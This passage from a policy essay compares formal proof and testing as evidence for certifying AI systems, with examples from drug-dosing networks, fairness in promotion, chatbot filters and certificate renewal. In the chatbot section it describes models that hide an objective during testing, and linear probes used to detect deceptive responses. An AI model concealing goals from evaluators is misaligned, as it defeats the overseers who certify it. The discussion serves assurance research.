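If *L* is 5 units and the pump has delivered 3.5 in the past hour, it delivers only 1.5 when the network requests 4. The total for the past hour can't exceed *L* just after a dose, and between doses it can only fall as earlier doses drop out of the hour. The limit therefore holds for any sequence of requests, even from a faulty network. An engineer can write and check this proof quickly, so a certifier should always ask for it.

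The proof doesn't show that 5 units is safe for a particular person. Blood sugar depends on the patient's body as well as the pump, so proving that it stays in a safe range requires a model of both. If the verification fails, the designer can change the controller and try again. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) suggests that lowering the maximum dose might be enough.

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, completed a proof of this kind for another drug, the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The proof has two parts:

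1. A verifier checks the network for every permitted input. If *c* is the current concentration, the dose must be small enough that *c* plus the highest extra concentration it can cause stays within the safe limit.
2. A proof in the language Rocq shows that a network with this property never exceeds the limit, however many doses it gives. By the time of the next dose, the concentration from earlier doses is already falling, so the same check is enough each time.

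If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre, the current concentration is 12, and each 100 milligrams of the drug adds at most 2, the network may give no more than 400 milligrams.

The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats an infection. A network that gave everyone a tiny dose would also respect the limit. The Rocq proof accepts the verifier's result as an assumption, so a fault in the verifier could invalidate the proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that this work takes a lot of time, which makes it unattractive where no critical safety property is at stake. For an insulin pump, a similar proof would be useful alongside clinical tests but couldn't replace them.

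### A staff-promotion system

Nobody can state exactly who deserves promotion, but a provider can state one part of fair treatment. Let *x* stand for everything the system knows about an employee except sex, and let *s* and *t* be two recorded values for sex. The property is:

for every *x*, *s* and *t*,  *f*(*x*, *s*) = *f*(*x*, *t*)

Researchers call this individual fairness. *FairQuant* (2024) presents a method for certifying it in neural networks and reports that an earlier tool needed several hours for a network with only 20 hidden units. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from networks that a verifier has proved fair for every possible input, then trains them in a way designed to keep them fair. In tests, ordinary training produced a network that treated 96.8% of cases fairly on census data, but only 25.6% on data about law students.

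A provider could also make the property true by not telling the system anyone's sex, but the system could still disadvantage women by marking down career breaks, which more women than men take. The proof would be correct but miss this effect, so the provider still needs to compare results for real groups of employees.

### A chatbot

For most of what people want from a chatbot, the answer to the first question is no. Verifiers can prove or disprove exact properties of small programs around the chatbot, such as a mail program or a filter. One problem set that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a filter meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The filter has 128 hidden units and receives each sentence as 30 numbers. The verifier has to show that the filter recognises every point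 in a region around a question and its rewordings. Such a proof would help ensure that the right questions reach the program that gives the disclosure, but it wouldn't cover the chatbot's other answers.

Neither testing nor current proof methods can establish some claims about chatbots. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests are often adequate for a stated kind of robustness. But tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

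Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal values for signs of deception. In a study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These figures are themselves test results, and they may not hold for other models or situations. Until better methods exist, a certificate for a chatbot shouldn't claim that the model has no hidden objectives.

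### Objections to the rule

**"Where possible" gives providers an excuse to skip proof.** A provider can say that a proof was impossible, and for most high-risk uses under the AI Act no outside inspector would check. Some assessment methods don't cover whether a proof was possible. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides verification into testing and controls, with no separate category for proof.

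The three questions make it easier to check a provider's excuse for not supplying a proof. The provider would have to record the exact property, the verifier, the hardware, the time limit and the result. Another engineer can test the claim that the verifier didn't reach a result on this condition in 24 hours, but not the claim that no suitable method exists. Standards could also list properties that verifiers routinely prove or disprove, such as dose limits, and require a reason for any missing proof.

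**A narrow proof can mislead buyers.** A hospital buyer who reads "formally verified" on an insulin pump may think the pump can't harm a patient. For government purchases, Taylor (2026) suggests in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that suppliers be required to state which constraints they checked, by what method and within what bounds of uncertainty. The pump's supplier could write on the label that release 2.1 has been proved to deliver no more than 5 units in any hour, but that this amount has not been proved safe for every patient.

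Malhotra and colleagues also propose that manufacturers list any unproved properties when they release a device. Some buyers won't read such a list, so certifiers should also avoid the general label "formally verified", as Keles recommends for software.

**The cost of proof favours large firms.** Small companies may have nobody who can write a formal specification. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) already eases a similar burden by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized firms. Lower safety requirements for these firms would be harder to justify, because an overdose from a drug pump is just as dangerous when a small company made the pump.

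Testing can also favour large firms, because collecting and labelling thousands of independent samples is expensive. Proving the hourly dose limit would probably cost less than running a clinical trial of the same property. The leading verifier's code is public, although some problems require a commercial optimiser, and several firms could share one proved dose limiter. Harder proofs still need specialists, but the question about proportionate cost spares small firms from such proofs when violating the property would do little harm.

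**A testing default removes the incentive to build provable systems.** Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures on companies and governments that favour tests of behaviour: to release products quickly, to keep up with other countries and to use whatever evidence is easiest to produce. Once regulators accept such tests, later rules are likely to accept them too. They think this cycle is reasonable to expect but don't claim to have proved it.

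The rule could even make the incentives worse. If "possible" depends on the provider's chosen design, a company with a verifiable network has to supply a proof, while a competitor whose network can't be verified only has to test. Regulators can avoid this by basing "possible" on the task instead. If a known design would do the job well and permit a proof at a proportionate cost, a provider who chooses another design should have to explain why.

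The known design must still do the job well. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of full scale to each pixel of a photograph. One of these networks labelled only 57.19% of the unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier could prove it correct and robust on 35.49% of the test images. Such a network would be a poor choice for most products, however easy it is to verify.

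Purchasing rules can also encourage formal proof. The US government's FIPS 140 programme has validated encryption products since 1995, and Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues that this validation created a market for trustworthy products. A buyer could likewise prefer AI systems with proofs of their critical limits. Regulators could accept a proof in place of specific tests, as aviation authorities do.

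### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate applies to one version of a system, but developers keep changing their models. Hamon and colleagues warn that some systems keep learning from new data and may behave very differently after a few updates. They raise the possibility of giving certificates an expiry date.

A date alone isn't enough, because an update can change a system the day after certification. Gariel and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring the network to stay fixed while in use. If engineers shrink the network or reduce its precision before installation, they have to measure its performance again or show that it differs from the original by an acceptably small amount.

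Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update or change in the operating domain. They point out that the tests can run automatically, with the same failure limit as before. The data are harder to renew, because a developer who keeps tuning a network against the same test pictures can end up with one that does well mainly on those. If a network is updated twelve times a year, supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with fresh pictures each time takes at least 35,940 labelled pictures a year.

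Repeated tests also give bad versions more chances to pass. If all twelve versions have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes a test designed to reject 95% of such versions.

A proof about a network also no longer applies once the network's weights change, but proving the property again doesn't require new data. For a small network, the developer can rerun the verifier in minutes. If the verifier finds a counterexample or stops without an answer, the new version has no proof, even if it performs better in tests.

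Proofs that don't depend on a network's weights remain valid after retraining. The hourly limit on the insulin pump is one example, because it holds for every possible request. The vancomycin proof is partly independent of the weights. The overdose theorem in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies to any network with the required property, so after retraining the developer has to recheck only that property. Malhotra and colleagues recommend the same approach for medical devices in general, so that a change to one part of the software requires new proofs only for the properties it affects.

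Both kinds of certificate can also lose their value when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. The vancomycin proof uses numbers for how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. If the patient's kidneys get weaker, the drug stays in the blood longer, and the proof no longer applies to this patient even though it is still correct for the old numbers.

| What changes | Test evidence | Formal proof |
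|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Repeat with fresh samples | Rerun the verifier, but keep proofs that hold for any network |
| The network's precision or size | Repeat on the installed version | Rerun on the installed version |
| The users or surroundings | Collect new samples | Check the assumptions again and widen the specification if necessary |
| Nothing that anyone has noticed | Sample real use at regular intervals | Monitor the assumptions during use |

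The certificate should therefore expire after any change that could affect its evidence, and it should also set a date for rechecking the surroundings. That date depends on how fast conditions change and how much harm a failure could do. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) supports such regular checks. It proposes one scale for evidence about a system's internal workings, including formal proof, and another for evidence about its performance in the world, on which continuous monitoring ranks highest.

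A system that keeps learning in use is the hardest to certify. If an insulin pump's network adapts to its user every day, a proof that the pump stays within its hourly dose limit could still hold, but last month's test results would apply to a network the pump no longer runs.
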